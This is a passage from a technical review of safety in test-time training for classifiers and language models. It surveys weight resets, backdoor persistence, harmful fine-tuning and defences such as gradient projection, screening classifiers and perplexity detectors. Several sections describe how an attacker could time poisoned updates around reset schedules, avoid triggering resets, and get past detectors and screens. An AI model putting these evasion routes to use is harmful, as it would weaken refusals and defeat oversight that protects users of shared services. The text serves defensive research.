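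These figures depend heavily on p, the restoration probability. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes CoTTA as restoring 0.1% of the weights per step. At that rate, the hostile change would take 1,000 steps to fall to 37%. CoTTA's predictions would take even longer to recover, because they come from a second copy of the network that keeps a slow running average of the restored weights. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that the best restoration probability varied between datasets. Choosing it on a single dataset, as an operator would have to do in practice, brought only a marginal gain.

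Restoration also works less well against an attacker who keeps sending hostile inputs. If every step pushes the weights by the same amount in the same direction and restoration then removes 1% of the accumulated change, the change levels off at 99 times the size of one push. If restoration removes 0.1%, the change levels off at 999 times the size of one push.

### Starting again every thousand steps

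Press and colleagues argued that restoration and similar methods only postponed the damage. They built a test called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which one kind of distortion gradually fades into another over 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. CoTTA scored 34.0% on the usual test, compared with 18.0% for a frozen model, but only 14.9% on the easiest level of CCC, where the frozen model scored 34.1%. All but one of the recent methods they tested eventually did worse than a frozen model. The exception, EATA, also did worse on a different network.

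The paper's own method, RDumb, adapts in the ordinary way and resets all the weights every 1,000 steps. It scored 49.3% on the easiest level and beat every earlier method on average.

This schedule leaves a lot of room for an attack. At 64 images per step, the model processes 64,000 images between resets. A poisoned update that arrived at a random moment would stay in the weights for 500 steps on average and affect about 32,000 later images. If an attacker knew the schedule and acted just after a reset, the update would last nearly the full 1,000 steps. An attacker who pushed the weights at every step could accumulate 1,000 pushes before the reset, almost the same ceiling as with 0.1% restoration. But a periodic reset removes the change completely, which restoration alone never quite does.

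Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, looked for a way to keep useful learning without these resets. They ran classifiers through the same set of distortions 20 times. On CIFAR-10-C, the RoTTA method fell from 75.4% accuracy to 29.7%, far below the frozen model's 56.5%. RDumb stayed at about 68%. Their method, PeTTA, rose from 75.7% to 77.0%.

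PeTTA measures how far the network's average internal features for each class have drifted from their starting values, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then adjusts two settings:

pull towards the original weights = drift × maximum pull

update rate = (1 − drift) × normal update rate

At a drift of 0.2, the model learns at 80% of its normal rate. At 0.9, it learns at 10%, and the pull is close to its maximum. This should slow an attack that moves the class averages a long way, but an attack that mislabels one particular picture might hardly move them.

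Lim, Hwang and Lee repeated the comparison in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) and got the opposite ranking. On a CCC stream where a frozen model had 17% accuracy, Hoang and colleagues measured about 36% for PeTTA and 25% for RDumb. On the CCC level of similar difficulty, Lim and colleagues measured 22.6% for PeTTA and 39.4% for RDumb. Part of the difference between the studies may come from the reset interval, because Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, while Press and colleagues reset it after 1,000 batches of 64. This wouldn't explain why PeTTA scored so much lower in the later study.

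### Resetting only when the model seems to be failing

Lim and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply after each of RDumb's resets, because the model had to learn everything again. Their method resets the weights only when the model's predictions start to crowd into a few classes. For each batch, it averages the model's raw scores, converts them to probabilities and calculates

concentration = Σ p log p

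With four classes at 25% each, the concentration is −1.39. If one class rises to 85% and the others fall to 5% each, it rises to −0.59. The system resets when the concentration exceeds its own running average. It resets layers starting from the output, and a larger excess resets more of them. In a network with 15 layers, a mild excess might reset only the last few.

The table gives Lim and colleagues' accuracy results on the three levels of CCC. For the two reset methods, they used a base called ROID, which already blends some of the original weights into the model as it adapts.

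| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| CoTTA | 17.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| PeTTA | 36.9% | 22.6% | 6.0% |
| ROID | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| ROID with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with Lim and colleagues' method | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

Both the timing and the extent of the resets affected the score. In a separate test on the hard level, the complete method scored 21.4%, compared with 17.2% when resets came at fixed intervals and 16.0% when each reset restored the whole network.

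An attacker might be able to avoid or misuse these resets. Su and colleagues' confident poison spreads its wrong labels across classes, which should keep the concentration low and delay a reset. An attacker could also send many pictures of one class to trigger resets and make the model discard what it had learned. That may do little damage, since Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets tended to improve accuracy, though only in streams without an attacker.

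A partial reset could also leave poison in the earlier layers. After the reset, the method pulls the weights it identifies as important back towards a record of their earlier values, to recover useful knowledge. If that record included a poisoned period, this step could bring back some of the poison that the reset had removed.

### Whether later training removes a planted behaviour

An operator who never resets the model has to rely on honest inputs to eventually overwrite the effects of hostile ones. Poisoned image classifiers often recovered when given clean images, but those attacks had lowered accuracy on ordinary images, so ordinary training could correct the damage. A backdoor is harder to remove this way because it affects the model's output only when a trigger appears.

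In a toy model, two weights both start at 0. The first affects only the answer to a rare trigger, and the second affects ordinary text. Poisoned text moves them to 0.3 and 0.2. The loss on honest text is half the squared distance between the second weight and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After 100 steps on honest text, the second weight is about 0.1, but the first is still 0.3 because the loss on honest text doesn't depend on it.

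If the system also shrinks both weights by 1% after each step, the first falls to 0.11 over the same 100 steps and keeps falling. The second settles at about 0.091 instead of 0.1, so the model loses about 9% of what it learned from the honest text. Pulling the weights back towards their original values can therefore remove a behaviour that nobody has found, which ordinary training may not do, but it also weakens everything else the model learned.

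*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies whether a backdoor planted in a model survives when users fine-tune the model after release. The attacker neither controls nor can predict this later training. The paper presents P-Trojan, an attack designed to survive it, and reports high success rates for the backdoor even after users fine-tune the model on unrelated tasks.

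The paper also reports that methods meant to reduce forgetting made the backdoor last longer, provided the model stayed good at the task the attacker had targeted. The methods tested include data replay, which mixes old examples into new training. In continual learning, an operator who makes useful updates last may therefore also make planted ones last.

P-Trojan's attacker has more control than someone who sends a chat message or publishes a web page, because the attacker prepares the model before release. Behaviour planted through a few test-time updates could fade much faster than P-Trojan's. If it is like the invented facts in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, how long it lasts will depend mainly on what the model trains on next, which the person who planted it usually wouldn't control.

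Injected updates may also fade within a single chat session. Updates strengthened Feng and colleagues' attack less when the mildest messages came last, perhaps because those messages partly overwrote the earlier training. However, the mild messages were still part of an attack and came only a few steps after the earlier ones.

### The value of learning that lasts

The case for keeping updates is that a model with frozen weights can't learn from its mistakes. Transformer's article compares such a model to the man in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes. Many researchers see this as a serious obstacle to general-purpose AI. Others disagree, including Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects larger versions of existing systems to achieve much the same result without lasting updates.

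Lim and colleagues measured how resets affect accuracy by running classifiers 20 times through four difficult distortions from ImageNet-C. With a full reset every 1,000 steps, accuracy was 35.6% on the first pass and 35.8% on the last. With their more selective resets, it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. On a different collection of drawings and other kinds of picture, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point between the first and last pass under either policy. Keeping updates therefore helped a lot on the first collection and hardly at all on the second, even though each stream repeated its own conditions.

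There is less evidence for language models. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents gained little from weight updates beyond what they gained from keeping earlier attempts in their context. TTT-E2E gets its intended benefit within a single sequence, so resetting it afterwards does not remove that benefit.

Transformer makes the opposing case that if a model updated its weights after every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Resetting the weights addresses both problems.

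For a chat service, this evidence favours resetting shared weights and keeping any lasting updates in a separate adapter for each user. A poisoned adapter can still harm its owner, but the owner also benefits from the learning and can ask for a reset. With shared weights, one user can harm others, who may never learn that anything has changed.

### Following an update into the next session

The studies of attacks on language models did not measure how long an injected update lasts. Feng and colleagues discarded each adapter when its session ended, and they did no further training when they tested the adapters on requests from other attack sequences. Khattar and colleagues used a setup closer to a shared service, but it had no separate users or sessions, and they didn't continue the runs on clean inputs to see whether the changes faded.

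These experiments therefore don't show whether a user's poisoned adapter would still weaken refusals ten sessions later. To find out, researchers could keep the adapter from a poisoned session, continue training it on harmless conversations, and send the harmful request again after one, ten and a hundred sessions. For a different test, Feng and colleagues built 400 harmless sessions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and these would be suitable here. The control would be an adapter trained only on the harmless sessions, since long training might weaken refusals without any attack.

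The same experiment could compare reset policies. If the service undid 1% of the remaining change after every message and each session had twelve messages, about 38% of the poisoned change would be left after eight sessions. The attack might lose its effect well before then or keep most of it, because a model's tendency to refuse doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the change in its weights.

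## Fine-tuning-service defences applied to updates that users trigger

A reset removes a poisoned update, but operators would also like to prevent the update from weakening the model's refusals. Companies that sell fine-tuning have faced a similar problem for several years. A customer uploads a dataset, the company trains a copy of its model on that data, and the customer uses the copy without seeing its weights.

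In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then followed almost any harmful instruction. The interface let them choose only the data and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Fine-tuning on ten other examples, which contained nothing openly toxic but taught the model to put obedience first, also made it follow harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets weakened refusals too, though less.

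Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, which *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. Most assume that the dataset is large enough to scan and that there is time to test the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. With TTT, the dataset may be a single query, the update can take milliseconds, and nobody reviews it.

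### Hardening the model beforehand

A developer can prepare a model so that harmful training has less effect on it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, do this by looking at how quickly the loss on harmful answers could fall if the weights moved a short distance ρ:

sharpness = harmful loss at the current weights − lowest harmful loss within distance ρ

The developer trains the model to refuse while keeping the sharpness of the harmful loss low, so harmful examples start out with small gradients. Sharpness is the difference between the harmful loss and its lowest value at nearby weights. If the harmful loss is 5.0 and the lowest value nearby is 3.0, the sharpness is 2.0, and a few training steps could make harmful answers much more likely, whereas a lowest value of 4.9 gives a sharpness of 0.1.

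Another approach simulates an attack during safety training and adjusts the starting weights so that the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards. TTT-E2E's outer loop already simulates test-time updates in much the same way, so its developers could add a penalty for learning quickly from harmful text. No one appears to have published an attempt at this.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen hardening methods and tested six of them on four open-weight models. They attacked each model by training it on 9,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. All 72 runs on hardened models left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six hardened models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one finished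 at 0.528. The clearest exception to these large increases was the Zephyr model hardened with VAA, which never scored above 0.069. But that model had already lost much of its ability before the attack, averaging 42.5% on general benchmarks compared with 66.4% for the unprotected Zephyr.

These results are less discouraging for TTT than for open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded a model can train it for as long as they like, but a TTT service decides how many steps a user gets. The session attack by Feng and colleagues used eleven steps. A defence that only delays the damage could be enough if the service then resets the weights.

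The experiment can't confirm this because the learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps, so the early results understate the effect of a short attack at the full learning rate. Delay also helps less with a cumulative adapter, because messages from many users can add up to thousands of steps.

Some of the fifteen methods are designed to make a model lose its general abilities when someone trains it on harmful data. This makes sense for a downloaded model, because the attacker is left with a useless model. On a shared adapter, the same defence would let one hostile user ruin the service for everyone, and a hostile web page could ruin an honest user's session.

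Hardening can also target the answer-prefix attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples of answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. When an attacker supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it 51.5% of the time and the retrained model 2.9%. The retrained model's safety also held up better under later fine-tuning, but harmful datasets could still break it.

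### Constraining the update

The same 2024 paper found that harmful fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer the most. Six training steps on 100 harmful pairs raised Llama 2's ASR from 1.5% to 87.9%. The proposed defence reduces the gradient from any answer token that has already become much more likely than it was under the original model. It multiplies the token's gradient by

weight = 2 / (1 + e^(β × rise))

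where the rise is the increase in the token's log-probability since training began. The setting β is 0.5 for the first answer token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's log-probability has risen by 2, its weight is 0.54 in first place, 0.04 in second to fifth place and 0.90 after that. Later tokens can therefore go on learning while the opening stays close to the original. In a full fine-tuning run on the harmful pairs, ASR reached 88.9% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the penalty.

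This defence does nothing for a single-step update. The rise is zero before the first step, so every weight is exactly 1 and the gradient is the ordinary one. One ordinary step was often enough for the few-shot attacks on single requests. A service that trains only on users' queries gets no benefit either, because its loss contains no answer tokens. The penalty could help a service that takes several steps on supplied examples. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses the tokens to protect by comparing an aligned model with its base version instead of by position, but it has the same limitation if those tokens never enter the loss.

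*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports that attacks with innocuous training data usually work by changing the first several tokens of an answer, and that letting an aligned model write the opening blocks them consistently. A TTT service could do this easily by switching off the adapter for the first few tokens. But the paper also presents a new fine-tuning attack that gets past defences of this kind.

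Longer training also weakens other constraints. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful pairs with several existing defences. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), which was 1.5% before training.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
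| Mixing in safety examples | 25.4% | 36.3% | 64.7% |
| Alternating between safety examples and user data | 12.0% | 26.5% | 55.8% |
| Safety examples with a secret trigger | 10.0% | 15.4% | 46.3% |
| Constraining the first answer tokens | 4.6% | 10.8% | 26.4% |

Their own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, changes the direction of the update. It calculates the gradient of the loss on a refusal, and if the user's gradient conflicts with it, removes the conflicting part. In the two-weight example from the first section, text A had the loss gradient (−3, 1), and one step on it raised the harmful answer's probability from 2% to 3.3%. Suppose that the loss on a refusal has the gradient (2, 1), so that the update which favours the harmful answer most also harms the refusal most. The inner product of the two gradients is −5, which means they conflict. Removing the conflicting part gives

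(−3, 1) − (−5/5) × (2, 1) = (−1, 2)

A step on this new gradient moves the weights by (0.1, −0.2). Its inner product with the harmful answer's gradient is zero, so the answer stays at 2%.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovers nearly all of a model's original safety, even after harmful fine-tuning, and remains effective over long training. They found that a single safety example is enough to estimate the main direction to protect. Of the defences that constrain the update, this looks best suited to TTT because it needs no dataset and only about one extra gradient per step.

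The operator would have to project the optimizer's step instead of the gradient if the service uses AdamW, as many do. AdamW's first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. If projection changes the gradient from (−3, 1) to (−1, 2), the signs stay the same, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the step is still about (0.1, −0.1). A general refusal direction might also miss narrow attacks. The adapters that Feng and colleagues poisoned became more compliant mostly on the attacker's own topic, and such a change may have only a small component along a direction estimated from one unrelated refusal.

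### Screening the text before training on it

A fine-tuning company can scan an uploaded dataset and reject it if it looks harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote their obedience examples to show how an attacker could get around such a scan, and He and colleagues later found ordinary lists and mathematics problems that did similar damage.

Some defences reduce the influence of suspicious examples instead of rejecting them. The Bayesian data scheduler described in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) weights each example by an estimate of how safe it is. Nguyen and colleagues weight the examples within each training batch, using what the hardened model has already learned about harmful text.

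Weighting examples relative to the rest of the batch doesn't work when the batch is one query. Suppose the weights in a batch must sum to one, and a harmful example scores 0.1 while seven harmless ones score 1 each. The harmful example gets 1.4% of the weight, but if it arrives alone, it gets 100%. A TTT service therefore needs to judge each text on its own, for example with a classifier.

Feng and colleagues tested such a screen on their session attack. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a model trained to label unsafe text, checked each of the first eleven messages separately, and the service ended the session at the first one labelled unsafe. This stopped all 100 attacks before the attacker could send the final request, which the earlier updates were meant to prepare for. The sessions ended at turn 6.56 on average, so the service had typically already trained on five or six messages.

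The screen model is about as large as the models it protected, so it adds noticeable computation to every message. The delay matters less in a service that answers first and trains afterwards, because the check can run while the user reads the answer. TTT-E2E trains before it answers, so every check would delay the reply.

This perfect score is weak evidence of how the screen would perform against an attacker who expects it. The sequences were fixed in advance, so the attacker couldn't rewrite a message after a rejection. The messages also became openly harmful well before the end, which makes them easy to recognise with or without TTT.

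To pass a screen, an attacker would probably try milder messages, but updates did not consistently help the study's two attacks of that kind. In one of them, the messages repeated the same instruction to translate an answer into another subject. The model's loss on them fell quickly, so the updates seem to have taught it little beyond that instruction. This suggests that the attacker faces a trade-off, because text mild enough to pass may not weaken the model much. However, these messages were not chosen for their gradients, unlike the harmless examples that He and colleagues used.

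### Checking the model after the update

An operator can instead test the updated model without inspecting the training text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing every adapter update against a fixed set of safety, privacy, jailbreak and ordinary-task prompts. With 100 prompts and 500-token answers, the model would generate 50,000 tokens to test an update made from one short message. That is practical once a night for an adapter the operator plans to keep, but not after every message.

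The perplexity detector in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* is a cheaper check, because the model only has to read. The provider keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of a compliant answer, and measures the perplexity of every opening before and after the update. An update that weakens refusals should make these openings easier to predict, so their perplexity should drop. The detector computes

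d = average drop / standard deviation of the drops

and flags the update if d is above a threshold chosen for each model, between 0.56 and 0.91 in the experiments.

Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector on four models with their few-shot attack, using five training steps on an adapter. They set each threshold on half of the requests and tested it on the rest. The detector caught every attack and flagged at most 2% of the harmless requests, which trained the model on general instructions or mathematics problems. But each model's test included only 50 harmless requests, so 2% is a single false alarm. Even if the detector flagged 5% of harmless requests in the long run, a test of that size would show no false alarms about 8% of the time.

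Feng and colleagues then applied the detector to their session attack on Qwen3-8B and, for comparison, to their 400 harmless WildChat sessions. One version of the detector compared the adapter at the end of the session with its starting state. The other scored each of the eleven updates separately and used the highest score. They tried the original threshold and new ones calibrated on half of the sessions, with a limit on how many harmless sessions each could flag during calibration.

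| What the detector scored | Threshold | Attack sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session | 0.770 (original) | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Whole session | 0.736 (2% limit) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 200 |
| Largest single update | 0.770 (original) | 80% of 100 | 81% of 400 |
| Largest single update | 1.363 (2% limit) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 200 |
| Largest single update | 1.153 (10% limit) | 6 of 50 | 6 of 200 |

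The whole-session version missed all 73 successful attacks. No threshold in the table separates attacks from ordinary conversations well enough to be useful.

The formula for d explains most of this. Few-shot training on compliant openings teaches the model to agree with harmful requests in general, so perplexity drops across most of the list. If the average drop is 5 and the standard deviation is also 5, d is 1 and the detector flags the update. A session adapter mostly affects the topic of its session. If one opening drops by 100 and the other 99 don't change, the average drop is 1, the standard deviation is about 10, and d is only about 0.1. The attacks and the reference list both came from JailbreakBench, so the list probably contained the request the attacker was working towards. A detector that looked for one large drop might do better, but nobody has tested one, and harmless conversations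 about sensitive subjects might produce large drops too.

The session attack got past the detector even though it wasn't designed to. Antonelli and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the detector, but they expect that one who learned or guessed the private list could probably evade it. Under Tramèr and colleagues' standard for image defences, both safeguards would have to be tested against attackers who know about them before anyone relied on them.

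### Twenty thousand false alarms

Even a detector that catches every attack can be hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches all 100 but also flags 2% of harmless requests:

false alarms = 0.02 × 999,900 ≈ 20,000

Only about one flag in 200 is a real attack. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless test requests with no false alarms, and the detector was tested on 50 per model.

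False alarms are a bigger problem in sessions, because each message is another chance for one. If a screen has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless message, independently of the others, about 20% of harmless eleven-message sessions will have at least one flag. Feng and colleagues ended the session at the first flag, and they don't report a false-alarm rate for their screen.

A person can't review 20,000 cases a day, so the response has to be automatic. TTT has an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning here, because the service can discard a flagged update and answer with the original weights. A fairly high false-alarm rate is tolerable, since the user loses some adaptation but still gets an answer. Discarding updates doesn't help with attacks that the detector misses, and the conversation itself can still manipulate a frozen model's output.

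Fine-tuning companies have more use for repair because their customers want to keep what the model learned. Nguyen and colleagues describe Safe LoRA as projecting a finished adapter onto directions associated with safe behaviour, and Antidote removes weights it identifies as harmful. A TTT service that resets after each request or session gains nothing from either, but one that stores an adapter for each user could repair each one before saving it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, no reliable method can yet certify that a model is still aligned after local fine-tuning or adapter merging, so a repaired adapter would still need testing.

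### Steering and inoculation during training

Two newer methods let the model train on bad text but try to stop it from learning the bad behaviour. Both push the model towards that behaviour during training and remove the push before anyone uses the model.

In preventative steering, the push is a vector that the developer adds to the model's internal activations at one layer. The vector is the average activation over answers that show the behaviour minus the average over answers that don't. In inoculation prompting, the push is an instruction, placed before each training example, that asks for the behaviour. The usual intuition is that the instruction already makes the bad text more likely, so training changes the weights less.

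Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared the two on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model on answers with an "evil" persona, and another model scored the results from 0 to 100. To measure any loss of useful learning, they also trained on evil answers written entirely in capitals and checked how much of the capitalisation the model picked up.

| Defence during training | Evil score, moderate data | Evil score, extreme data | Capital letters learned |
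|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 91.7 | 99.4% |
| Steering | 1.3 | 33.3 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompts | 2.0 | 31.6 | 54.8% |

Stronger settings almost eliminated the evil persona but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. When the model already had the persona before training, steering lowered the persona score by 61 points compared with training without a defence, while inoculation lowered it by less than one point. This advantage could matter for a stored adapter that someone has already poisoned.

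Both methods would need little enough compute for TTT, since adding a vector takes almost none. The service could apply either method to every update, without having to identify hostile queries, but ordinary users would then lose some of what they wanted the model to learn. The vector must also match the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Random vectors and a vector for flattery left 95% to 98% of the evil score in place, so an operator would have to know in advance which behaviours to guard against.

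Inoculation prompts teach the model to associate the bad behaviour with an instruction, so a user of a chat service can bring the behaviour back by typing a similar instruction. In a session-persistent system, the person who wrote the poisoned training text can do this in the next message. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replace the instruction with a new token that they teach the model beforehand and remove before release, so that no user can type it. In their main tests, typing the original English instruction produced misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after an earlier version of inoculation, and at most 8% of the time after inoculation with the new token.

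They conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. An attacker with the model's weights could find prompts that brought it back on two of the three models. The method also failed to prevent flattery and harassment. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used ordinary inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6, but those runs happen long before users see the model.

The method would need some adapting for single queries. Half of the training pairs in the experiments were clean examples that helped the model keep desirable behaviour, so a one-query update would need clean examples added at every step. Query-only training is a harder problem for both methods, because the bad behaviour in the experiments appeared in the answers, and a user's question contains no answer. A vector for "complying with harmful requests" might therefore have no effect, or it might still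 cancel the part of the update that weakens refusals. Researchers could test this by repeating the eleven-update session attack with such a vector switched on during training and measuring how much ordinary users' sessions still benefit from their updates.
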